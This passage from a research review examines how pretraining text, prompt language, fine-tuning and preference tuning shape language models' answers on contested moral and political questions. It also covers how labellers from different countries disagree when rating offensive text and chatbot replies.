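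The paper is inconsistent about whether the model is more restrictive or more permissive than people outside WEIRD countries. One passage describes it as more restrictive on the personal questions, but this is probably a slip. WEIRD publics are more accepting, so answers close to theirs should be more permissive than opinion in a country like Egypt. In its discussion of suicide and prostitution, the paper also treats a negative gap as greater permissiveness.

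Some of the lost variety comes from the method. Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon and Tunisia all used Arabic questionnaires, so they share a single model score, and Argentina and Guatemala share one for Spanish. Sharing a language can't explain why scores for unrelated languages also converge, which is the more important result. These results come from only one small model, GPT-4o-mini.

Models that are better at a language do not reliably match its speakers' opinions more closely. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared three sizes of Google's Gemma with three successive OpenAI models in Danish, Dutch, Portuguese and English. They asked each model to imagine surveying random people on a topic, then correlated the share of invented respondents in favour with real survey results. As the Gemma models got better at a language, their answers fitted its speakers' opinions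 more closely, in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models this was clearly true only of English, and in Dutch the fit got worse. The best correlations were only around 0.4.

Danish and Dutch were the useful cases because each is spoken mainly in one country. Danish prompts should have produced Danish opinions if pretraining text determined the answers, and American opinions if English-language post-training did. Answers in Dutch were closer to American opinion than to Dutch opinion in five of the six models. The same was true of answers in Danish for three models and of answers in Portuguese for none.

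There are two reasons to be cautious about those counts. Opinion is similar across the countries compared, with most correlations between 0.7 and 0.95, so small differences decide which country ranks closest. The models also gave inconsistent answers when researchers repeated a question, and a model's consistency predicted its fit better than its language skill did. The prompt is also less suited to this report because it asks what other people think, not what is right.

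Still, a model could speak Danish well without sharing Danish opinions. It can learn grammar and vocabulary from translated manuals, product pages and encyclopedia articles, which contain little about whether divorce is acceptable. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that better language skill helps up to a threshold, by improving a model's cultural knowledge and ability to follow instructions, and that beyond that threshold other factors matter more.

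*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) was a much broader study, covering 11 models, 16 languages and 14 political and social topics, including gender and immigration. For every combination, the model wrote ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten meant to be neutral. The researchers converted the passages to numerical form and measured where the neutral ones fell between the model's own arguments for and against. They call this the neutral point.

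The wording of the request accounted for 88% of the variation in individual passages, and the language, topic and model together accounted for the other 12%. Within that 12%, language and its interactions with topic explained about five times as much as everything to do with the model. The average of ten models also predicted how the eleventh would shift across languages and topics, with a correlation of 0.61. Since the models came from nine developers in five countries, this points to something they have in common. Overlapping web text is an obvious candidate, but every model also received the same translated prompts, and Amayuelas and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations.

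Amayuelas and colleagues compared the shifts with the cultural values of each language's speakers and found no match beyond chance. No language was consistently more conservative, and two languages that diverged on one topic could converge or swap places on another. This counts against the idea that each language carries its society's outlook, but the measure isn't well suited to testing that idea, because the neutral point is relative to the arguments the model writes for each side. If a model argued one side more forcefully in Greek than in English, its neutral point could move even if its neutral passages made the same points in both languages.

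### English as an internal working language

Answers may converge partly because a model does some of its work in something close to English, even when the question and answer are in another language. A language model processes text through a series of layers, then converts the last layer's output into the next word. Researchers can apply the same conversion to an earlier layer's output to see which word the model would have produced had it stopped there, a technique called the logit lens.

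*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) gave the first such evidence for Llama 2, whose training text was 89% English. When the model translated French into Chinese, English words appeared in the middle layers before the Chinese ones did. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found the same effect for sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, in the words that carry the meaning. They also tried steering the models by adding a pattern to a model's internal state to push its output in a chosen direction. Patterns computed from English text worked better than patterns computed from the language the model was using. This adds to the logit lens evidence by showing that the English-like state affects what the model writes.

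English has this role because it dominates the training text. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) examined two models trained on large amounts of Japanese. Both used Japanese internally when processing Japanese, and a mixture of English and Japanese when processing French or Chinese. Newer models may depend less on any one language, but accounts differ. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites evidence that multilingual models often fall back on English internally, while *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites work on Claude 3.5 Haiku that found concepts not tied to any language.

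None of this shows that a model that processes other languages in an English-like form also adopts the values of English speakers. *Do Llamas Work in English?* raises the possibility that an English pivot could bias a model towards Anglocentric patterns, but doesn't test this on moral questions. A model might represent "divorce" in a form close to the English word and still attach different judgments to it in Polish. If it instead attaches the same judgments to that form in every language, that would help explain why GPT-4o-mini gave similar answers about divorce in so many languages.

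Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The closest test on moral questions, *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026), varied the language of this reasoning separately from the language of the dilemma. It used 847 dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English but sided with them in Chinese.

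Across nine models, changing the language of the reasoning moved the share of harsh verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for changing the language of the dilemma. So a model that reads a Chinese question but reasons in English may give an answer closer to its English one. Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese even when told to. Comparisons that change only the language of the question may therefore understate the effect that text in that language could have.

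The size of the reasoning effect is uncertain because Li and colleagues used prompts with instructions such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". Such an instruction sets the language, but it also gives the model a Chinese identity, which could change the verdict by itself. Li and colleagues therefore ran a separate control experiment.

### What added pretraining does

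None of the language comparisons examines the training text directly. Outsiders don't know what Polish text GPT-4 was trained on, so they infer its influence from the answers. The strongest causal evidence comes from research on political questions, where the language of the prompt clearly affects the answers. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tried several ways of shifting nine models' positions on disputes such as those over Kashmir and the Aegean islands. Changing the language worked better than rephrasing the question or supplying arguments, and the models tended to favour the country whose language the prompt used.

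Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced such an effect back to the training text in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*. They argue that governments that control the media also shape what models learn, without dealing with an AI company. The paper consists of six studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries.

In the first study, Waight and colleagues looked for government-directed text in CulturaX, the multilingual web collection that Sahu and colleagues also audited. They started with about 530,000 newspaper articles that they had traced to scripts from the Chinese authorities, and about 199,000 more from an app that teaches official ideology. They found 3.1 million documents that shared long runs of words with these articles, which is 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX and about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia.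 Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove this wording just by blocking official sources.

Unlike CulturaX, the training data of the leading chatbots are not public, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised the official wording. Waight and colleagues took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state material, gave the first ten words of each to GPT and Claude models, and checked whether they supplied the rest. The models came close to the original wording for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models were trained on the text, but it doesn't show that the text changed their answers.

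In the third study, an experiment, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese text, to make three versions. They trained the first on scripted news articles; the second on other news from state-controlled media, matched by topic, year and length; and the third on ordinary Chinese web pages, with state-coordinated text removed. They then gave all the versions the same fine-tuning, mostly in English, so that the models could answer questions. They used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version that had no added text.

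After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer in Chinese was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. This figure doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers were, but some of the changes were large. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages both said yes. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country.

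All three kinds of text made answers more favourable, and scripted news did so most. Its larger effect than other state-controlled news suggests that the scripting had an effect beyond the subject matter or the language. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to Japanese and other languages that share written characters with it. English answers changed less. Waight and colleagues got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

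A referee for *Nature* objected that the experiment is unlike commercial training, in which official text is a small part of a huge mixture that includes neutral and critical writing. A small model trained almost entirely on propaganda will predictably repeat it. The order of training adds to the problem, because later text tends to influence models more and the added articles came last. Waight and colleagues accept that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles real training, and present it as showing a plausible mechanism. That seems right, because the experiment shows that added text can change a model's opinions but gives no usable estimate of how much it has changed those of GPT or Claude.

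The fourth and fifth studies tested commercial models for the same effect. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one given in Chinese and one in English, with both translated into a single language. On questions about China, they picked the answer originally given in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8%, no better than guessing, which counts against the explanation that the model is simply more positive in Chinese. With a model as judge, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, and the pattern also held for questions written by real users.

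The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Waight and colleagues asked two GPT and two Claude models about each country's government, institutions and leaders, in that language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more the local-language answers tended to favour its government. This pattern mostly did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages. The result is still a correlation, and people in countries with a controlled press may write more favourably about their government for other reasons, including fear. The models in the main audits date from 2024 or earlier, but Waight and colleagues report replicating the memorisation, Chinese-English and 37-country results with the newest models available at publication.

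### From governments to abortion and the family

Waight and colleagues studied opinions about governments, not about abortion, divorce or duties to parents, but part of the mechanism should carry over to those subjects. Pretraining works the same way whatever the subject, and even ordinary Chinese web pages shifted the Llama model's answers somewhat, so text doesn't have to be propaganda to have an effect. The ten-point gap between Swedish and Polish is what one would expect if text about abortion had a similar effect.

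The conditions that make state media influential are less common in writing on moral questions. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have most influence when it produces a great deal of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and confined to one country. A ministry that scripts the news can meet all these conditions. Religious denominations, which Waight and colleagues name among the institutions that could shape training data, might come close on abortion. But most writing about marriage and parents comes from many people who disagree with one another, and it appears in advice forums, novels, court rulings and magazines. Such text contains several positions for a model to learn and no single phrasing to memorise.

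Haslett and colleagues found that asking moral questions in Chinese only slightly reduced the models' lean towards American views, whereas switching to Chinese has a large effect on how models describe the Chinese government. The Chinese-language web contains a great deal of coordinated text about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party. There may be nothing comparable on moral questions such as divorce, in which case the model would have less Chinese text to offset what it learned from English.

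A side study by Waight and colleagues shows how strong that English-language influence can be on a practical question. They asked three models at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses, using the main languages of 59 countries. The American schedule was the most common answer whatever the language. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the local age about 17% of the time if nearly all speakers of the language lived in that country, and about 8% of the time if only 60% did. Each country has an official vaccine schedule that a model could have learned. Local views on whether an eldest child may move abroad could be even easier to lose, because that question has no official answer.

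A direct test would repeat the Llama experiment with Polish and Swedish writing about abortion, mixed into a varied collection of training text instead of added at the end. It would also need realistic post-training. When Waight and colleagues translated their fine-tuning examples into Chinese, the effect of the added articles became smaller, even though the examples were general instructions not chosen to correct the model's politics.

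## Tests of later training: what fine-tuning and preference tuning change

Post-training can change a model's opinions even when nobody chose the data for that purpose, as the translated fine-tuning examples in the Llama experiment suggest. To measure how much each stage changes them, researchers compare a model's answers before and after that stage, or train copies of one model on different data.

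### American groups and seven countries

The first large comparison of this kind covered only the United States. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Some were base models, and the companies had tuned the others to suit human preferences. The researchers compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats, widowed people and people earning less than $30,000 a year. For each question, a model's agreement with a group is

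$$1-\frac{W(D_{\text{model}},D_{\text{group}})}{N-1},$$

where $N$ is the number of options and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement of probability along the scale that turns one distribution of answers into the other. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon score, this one counts "a great deal" as closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all". A perfect match scores 1.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 (tuned) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
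|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

The answers from OpenAI's base model matched the views of liberals and very conservative people about equally, and matched the views of poor people more than those of rich people. The tuned models' answers leaned towards the views of liberals and the rich, but they matched the views of every group in the table, including liberals, less closely than the base model's answers did.

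This is because text-davinci-003 usually gave one option a probability above 0.99, and such certainty lowers the score. If a group splits 60 to 40 between two options, a model that splits evenly scores 0.9, while a model that always gives the majority answer scores 0.6. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 had converged on the most common answers of liberals and moderates and no longer reflected the disagreement within those groups. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

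OpenAI's tuned models best matched groups that resembled the InstructGPT labellers in some ways, since many of those labellers were young and had college degrees. Almost none of the labellers were over 65, and people over 65 were among the groups the models matched worst. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the models had absorbed the labellers' opinions, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or the labellers behind its commercial models. Moreover, AI21's tuned model answered much like the base models, and even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 agreed most with conservatives on religion.

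Ryan and colleagues extended the comparison to seven countries: the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. They gave nine models the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in all seven countries had answered. Two were base models, three were fine-tuned versions and four were finished chat models, so the study covers only four training processes.

All four processes moved the answers towards American opinion relative to opinion in Nigeria, China and Jordan. Before post-training, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points more similar to Nigerians' than to Americans', whereas Llama 2 Chat's were 3.5 points more similar to Americans'. The difference in favour of American opinion grew from 0.3 points to 4.5 when compared with Jordan, and from 1.4 to 3.1 when compared with China. It did not change significantly when compared with Germany or Australia, which fits a shift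 towards richer Western countries in general better than one towards the United States alone.

American raters can't be the direct cause in three of the four cases, because those chat models learned from GPT-4's judgments rather than people's. Llama 2 Chat did learn from people's judgments, but Meta has not released the version between fine-tuning and preference tuning, so outside researchers can't separate the raters' effect from that of fine-tuning.

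Another test by Ryan and colleagues distinguishes the effects of the two stages more clearly, though it measures comprehension. Models read transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word, then tried to guess the word. One round of fine-tuning raised Mistral's accuracy by 29.3 points on American English, 20.3 on Nigerian English and 15.2 on Indian English. Preference tuning changed accuracy much less.

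### Whether a base model has opinions to compare

These before-and-after comparisons assume that a base model's survey answers reflect its values, which is doubtful. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave survey questions to three newer base models and found that each chose the first option listed at least 94.9% of the time. They concluded that these answers were not value preferences and left them out of their analysis.

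Santurkar and colleagues got similar results when they reordered the options, so their findings don't just reflect a habit of choosing the first one. But a base model might have absorbed a Western outlook from its training text and be unable to express it in a multiple-choice test. If fine-tuning then taught it to answer such questions, the outlook would seem to come from the fine-tuning. The shift that Ryan and colleagues found is therefore good evidence that finished chat models answer more like Americans than their base models do, but weaker evidence that the American views came from post-training.

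Post-training pushes different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base models with their tuned versions to see whether tuning favoured cultural norms or personal preferences. Llama moved furthest towards allowing personal preferences and Qwen moved slightly that way, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards following cultural norms. The researchers suggest that training a model to be respectful favours norms, while training it to be helpful favours the user's wishes. If so, two models trained to be good assistants could give different advice to an eldest child who wants to move abroad.

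Post-training can also narrow a model's cultural range without changing its moral views. *Why Are All LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* compared models at successive training stages and found that post-training reduced the range of countries they mention. This fits the drop in cultural content that Sahu and colleagues found in post-training data. A model that mostly mentions the same few countries may have fewer examples to use when a user asks about marriage, but the countries it names don't show how it will answer a question about what a spouse should do.

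### Fine-tuning and answers on abortion

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, avoided the multiple-choice problem by letting models answer freely. They took questions that people in 75 countries had written for the PRISM dataset and selected 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, and family and relationships. At regular points during training, each model wrote five answers to each of the 550 questions. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

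Their main measure, drift magnitude, is the change in a stance's average probability between the start and end of a training stage. For example, if a model's answers on abortion go from 20% supportive to 50% supportive, the drift is +0.30.

The researchers fine-tuned small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an earlier OpenAI model wrote. On immigration, the 3-billion-parameter Llama became much more neutral after training on WildChat (+0.38), and most of that change came in the first 9% of training. After training on Alpaca, its neutrality barely changed (+0.01) and its support for immigration rose by 0.15. Models trained on WildChat were more neutral on the other topics too.

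These differences match the fine-tuning data. Of the items related to the 11 topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral, while 67% in Alpaca were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat items, 62% were refusals and 38% discussed the topic in a balanced way. Neither dataset was built to teach a view on immigration or abortion, and the models learned their stances as a side effect of learning to follow instructions. OpenAI's models, rather than hired writers, produced the example answers in both datasets.

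Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference tuning. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual method with a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, and SimPO is a simpler variant of DPO. With two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the stances on abortion stayed close to those set by fine-tuning. On UltraFeedback, the probability of supporting abortion rose by 0.05 with PPO, 0.07 with DPO and 0.11 with SimPO.

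The paper calls such changes minimal, which is fair for abortion but less so for some other topics. Support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. Even so, fine-tuning generally had a larger effect.

### Preference data with a real disagreement

Bhatia and colleagues traced the small effect of preference tuning to the similarity of the answers being compared. In most pairs from both datasets, the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style. When a labeller picks the clearer of two neutral answers on abortion, for example, that choice does not train the model to be less neutral.

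To test this explanation, the researchers had a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows the resulting changes on abortion for the small Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat.

| Preferred answer | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
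|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports abortion | PPO | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Supports abortion | DPO | +0.84 | −0.86 | +0.02 |
| Supports abortion | SimPO | +0.43 | −0.40 | −0.03 |
| Opposes abortion | PPO | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Opposes abortion | DPO | −0.05 | −0.85 | +0.90 |
| Opposes abortion | SimPO | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

DPO made a mostly neutral model strongly support or strongly oppose abortion, depending only on which answers the researchers marked as better. This is the clearest evidence so far that preference tuning can determine a model's position on a contested moral question. According to the paper, DPO generally strengthens a stance the model already leans towards and only partly instils one it doesn't. The immigration results fit this pattern, but on abortion the model moved as far towards opposition as towards support.

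The differences between the methods are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues used the settings that earlier work recommended, which gave DPO a learning rate 20 times that of the other two methods. A higher learning rate changes the model more at each step, so it may account for some of DPO's advantage.

They attribute PPO's lack of effect to its penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, and a smaller penalty did allow larger changes. PPO may also have had no effect because it learns from answers the model writes itself. If nearly all of these are neutral on abortion, the reward model has few answers opposing abortion to reward. The zeros in the table do not hold for every starting model. In the paper's full results, PPO shifted another model's answers by 0.35 towards opposing abortion.

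These experiments used small models and English questions. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 blog post in which Engels and colleagues reported a similar pattern in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini, so fine-tuning may also be important in larger models.

### How a majority in the data becomes a larger majority

Real training data on contested questions usually contain more than one side. Liu and colleagues tested what a model learns when the data contain both sides in unequal amounts. They used survey questions whose most common answer differed between two American groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no more than a high-school education, or evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair of groups, they built 11 training sets, with the first group's share of the answers ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

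They trained three base models on these sets in five ways. All five started with fine-tuning, and some added DPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a question and learns from those that score above the group's average.

If $n_1$ of the model's answers match the first group's most common answer and $n_2$ match the second's, the agreement score is

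$$\text{Agr}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}.$$

A score of 0.5 means that the model matches both groups equally. The amplification score compares this with $p$, the first group's share of the training data:

$$\text{Amp}=\begin{cases}\text{Agr}-p & \text{if } p>0.5,\\ p-\text{Agr} & \text{if } p<0.5.\end{cases}$$

Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic and, on 100 questions, the model gives the Democratic answer 84 times, the Republican answer 14 times and some other answer twice. Its agreement score is 84/98, or 0.86, and its amplification score is 0.86 − 0.70, or 0.16.

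The next table shows the paper's amplification scores in percentage points, averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups. Because an agreement score can't exceed 1, the highest possible average is 25.

| Training | Questions covered in training, reworded | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
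| Fine-tuning, DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On reworded versions of questions in the training data, the models' answers leaned towards the majority view more strongly than the data did. On questions the data had not covered, their answers still shifted towards the majority group's views, but by less than that group's share of the data. A model trained mostly on one society's answers about abortion might therefore exaggerate that society's view of abortion but lean less strongly towards its view of divorce.

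Some of the amplification comes from the scoring. A model that had learned a 70–30 split exactly would give the majority answer a probability of 0.7. But the score counts only the most probable answer, so the model would be scored as giving the majority answer every time. When Liu and colleagues used the full distributions instead, amplification was smaller, especially for fine-tuning alone, but did not disappear. It also remained when they mixed in ordinary training data and when they started from models already trained to follow instructions.

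When the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering, they still picked up the majority's preference but no longer exaggerated it, and their agreement scores roughly tracked the proportions in the data. This is encouraging because many recent chatbots reason before they answer. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning used in fine-tuning and DPO to support answers the researchers had already chosen, and a commercial model's reasoning may not follow the mix of views in its data so closely.

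All the groups in this experiment are American, so it shows how a model treats a majority view but not which country's view is most common in real training data. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) comes closer to testing national cultures. It trains models towards one end of each of six dimensions that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare countries, and finds that post-training reduces their ability to take up other perspectives when prompted.

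### Undoing a lean that fine-tuning has set

Liu and colleagues tested whether later training can correct a model that favours one group, using 11 versions of Llama 3.1 whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of fine-tuning on roughly balanced data brought every version to equal agreement with both parties.

Preference tuning was much less reliable. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and correcting a strong lean took data with a clear majority of the other party's answers. When training included DPO and then GRPO, four of 11 Llama versions, five of 11 Qwen versions and eight of 11 OLMo versions never reached equal agreement, whatever mixture the last stage used. DPO followed by GRPO amplified majorities least, but it also preserved the original lean most.

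An early lean also made models harder to sway with a prompt. The researchers told models that other people or researchers favoured the opposing group's answer. This changed 21% of the answers it could have changed among models that had been neutral throughout two stages of training, compared with 2% or less among models that had leaned towards the same party throughout.

Models can pick up a lean from answers unrelated to politics or religion. Liu and colleagues had pairs of Llama models with opposite leans answer 5,000 questions on common sense, general knowledge or mathematics, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models moved towards their teachers' preferences, including when teacher and student belonged to different model families. A chatbot might therefore pass on its views to a model trained on its output even if every question about abortion or marriage were removed.

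### When preference tuning matters

The results on preference tuning seem to conflict because the experiments used different data. Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary preference datasets, which contain few real disagreements about values, change a model's stances little. This is consistent with Durmus and colleagues' earlier finding that more preference tuning did not strongly affect whose opinions a model resembled. Preference tuning had large effects when every comparison involved a disagreement, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments and the clashing pairs that Bhatia and colleagues built. Even then, it did not easily reverse a strong lean from fine-tuning unless the opposing answers were clearly in the majority.

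Ordinary preference tuning changes little, but OpenAI's older models may be an exception. In Santurkar and colleagues' figures, the difference between a model's agreement with liberals and its agreement with very conservative people was 0.033 for text-davinci-002 and 0.060 for text-davinci-003, the version trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI may have used preference comparisons with more disagreement than the public datasets contain, or it may have optimised harder. Outsiders can't check because the data are private.

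An assistant doesn't always adopt the preferences of the reward model used to train it. Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model used to train the chatbot Starling. They had it score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. It ranked the United States above 99.4% of the other countries. For the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, its ranking correlated at 0.93 with Americans' opinions. But Starling's ranking resembled that of its base model, Mistral, and not that of the reward model. Ryan and colleagues infer that a reward model has little influence on subjects that are missing from the training prompts.

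Reward models can also resemble different groups from those that OpenAI's tuned models resembled. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the same American groups and found the closest match with less-educated people from the South. The order of the groups was similar across the seven models, with an average correlation of 0.67. These results might reflect a shared lean in the preference data. They might also arise because less-educated Southerners' answers are more evenly spread across the options, since the scoring method favours a match between a model that scores the options about equally and a group whose answers are divided.

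On abortion, the example answers used in fine-tuning usually affect a model's answers more than preference tuning does. Preference tuning can override those examples when the comparisons cover abortion and the candidate answers take different positions on it. In public preference data the candidate answers rarely differ in this way, which limits what a developer can achieve by changing only the raters.

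## How far labellers from different societies disagree

Changing the raters can change a model only if the new raters judge the same answers differently. Several teams have tested whether people from different countries disagree in this way, mostly by asking them whether a piece of text is offensive, hateful or unsafe. These judgments are partly moral, but they differ from opinions on abortion or divorce, so the results apply only partly to contested moral questions.

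### Offensive comments in 21 countries

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 English social media comments, from a set of 4,554, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from every region rated each comment. Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half used their own. Everyone also completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Haslett and colleagues later gave to models.

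*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of the same ratings, found significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. Participants from Arab countries gave the highest average offensiveness score, 1.19, followed by Latin Americans at 1.13. Oceania and the Sinosphere, the group that includes China, shared the lowest average, 0.80. The differences remained after accounting for age, gender or social status. Giving participants a definition of offensiveness narrowed them somewhat, so a developer's instructions can probably reduce these differences but not eliminate them.

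With so many participants, even small differences are easy to detect. The gap between the highest and lowest regions was 0.39 points on a scale that apparently ran from 0 to 4, or about 0.3 of the standard deviation of ratings within a region. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, about eleven times as much as country (2.9%) and region (0.7%) together.

The 2.9% measures only how harsh a country's labellers were on average. If Egyptians rated insults to religion more harshly than Australians did, and swearing less harshly, the two differences could cancel out. Labellers from different countries could therefore disagree sharply on particular topics even though the figure is low.

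Davani and colleagues found that disagreement between regions depended on the topic. On their measure, it averaged 0.47 for comments that mentioned a social group defined by religion, gender or sexual orientation. It averaged 0.41 for other comments, which they had picked because earlier raters disagreed about them, and 0.31 for comments that contained moral language but had not been picked for earlier disagreement.

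One of the most divisive comments was a question about whether growing American support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most raters from the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American groups found it offensive, while most from Oceania, the Sinosphere, sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe did not. The groups didn't split along the usual line between religious and secular societies. Raters could also have been offended for opposite reasons, either by the condemnation of abortion or by the suggestion that God's law is open to question.

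Single examples like this are weak evidence, since a region's verdict could come from just three people. Even if opinion on a comment were evenly divided in every region, majority votes of three people would split the eight regions four against four 27% of the time.

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) provides better evidence that country matters. It compared agreement between labellers from different countries with agreement between randomly assembled groups, which would be similar if nationality made no difference. Labellers from culturally distant countries agreed significantly less than the random groups did, and those from closely related countries agreed more.

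Whether a country's labellers are stricter or more lenient than others is less consistent across datasets. Chinese participants gave the lowest offensiveness scores in the D3CODE data, averaging below 0.6. But in *Multi3Hate* (2024), a multilingual dataset with labellers from five countries, Chinese labellers marked about 63% of items as hate speech and Americans only 51%. The two datasets used different material, questions and participants. More than two-thirds of D3CODE's Chinese participants were between 30 and 50, compared with less than half in every other country. A developer who expects Chinese labellers to be stricter, or more lenient, could easily be wrong.

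### Ratings of chatbot conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For one set of 990 conversations, the researchers recruited 173 raters in the United States and India and obtained 60 to 70 ratings of each conversation. For a second set, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations, and the researchers later excluded 19 raters for poor-quality work. The paper analyses only the American set, so it does not estimate how far Indians and Americans differed.

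Its most striking result is that in-house safety experts' labels differed from the majority verdict of ordinary raters in 34% of conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. A company that hires only labellers who agree with its own staff, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, would remove some of this disagreement before training begins.

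*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to contested moral questions. It contains 8,011 live conversations between 1,500 people born in 75 countries and 21 models. The researchers asked each person for two conversations on any subject, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

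Americans raised abortion more often than participants from any other region did. Abortion is disputed worldwide, but Americans seem especially likely to bring it up when people choose a controversial subject for themselves. If a preference dataset lets users choose the topics, its questions about abortion may therefore come mostly from Americans, even if its raters come from everywhere.

Preferences between models also varied by region. Compared with their overall rankings, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because random samples of 100 participants also changed the order of the top ten models. Participants in different regions also discussed different topics. Kirk and colleagues used equal numbers of each type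 of conversation to reduce this difference, but the topics within each type still varied.

Comparing people who asked the same question rules out differences in topic. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?" Across such groups, people still disagreed about which answers were good, so differences in topic can't explain all the disagreement. But the groups are too small to show how much of it comes from differences between countries.

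People within the same country also disagreed a lot. In the American sample, which Kirk and colleagues had matched to the census, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the answers shown, so a chatbot chosen by Americans would not have been most Americans' first choice.

### From a group's average to one labeller

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what an individual thinks from the average of that person's group. Suppose 100 labellers in each of two countries compare two replies to an eldest child, one encouraging a move abroad and the other advising the child to stay with ageing parents. If 60 labellers in the first country and 40 in the second prefer the advice to stay, the difference between the countries is real, but a labeller's country is still a poor guide to which reply that labeller prefers.

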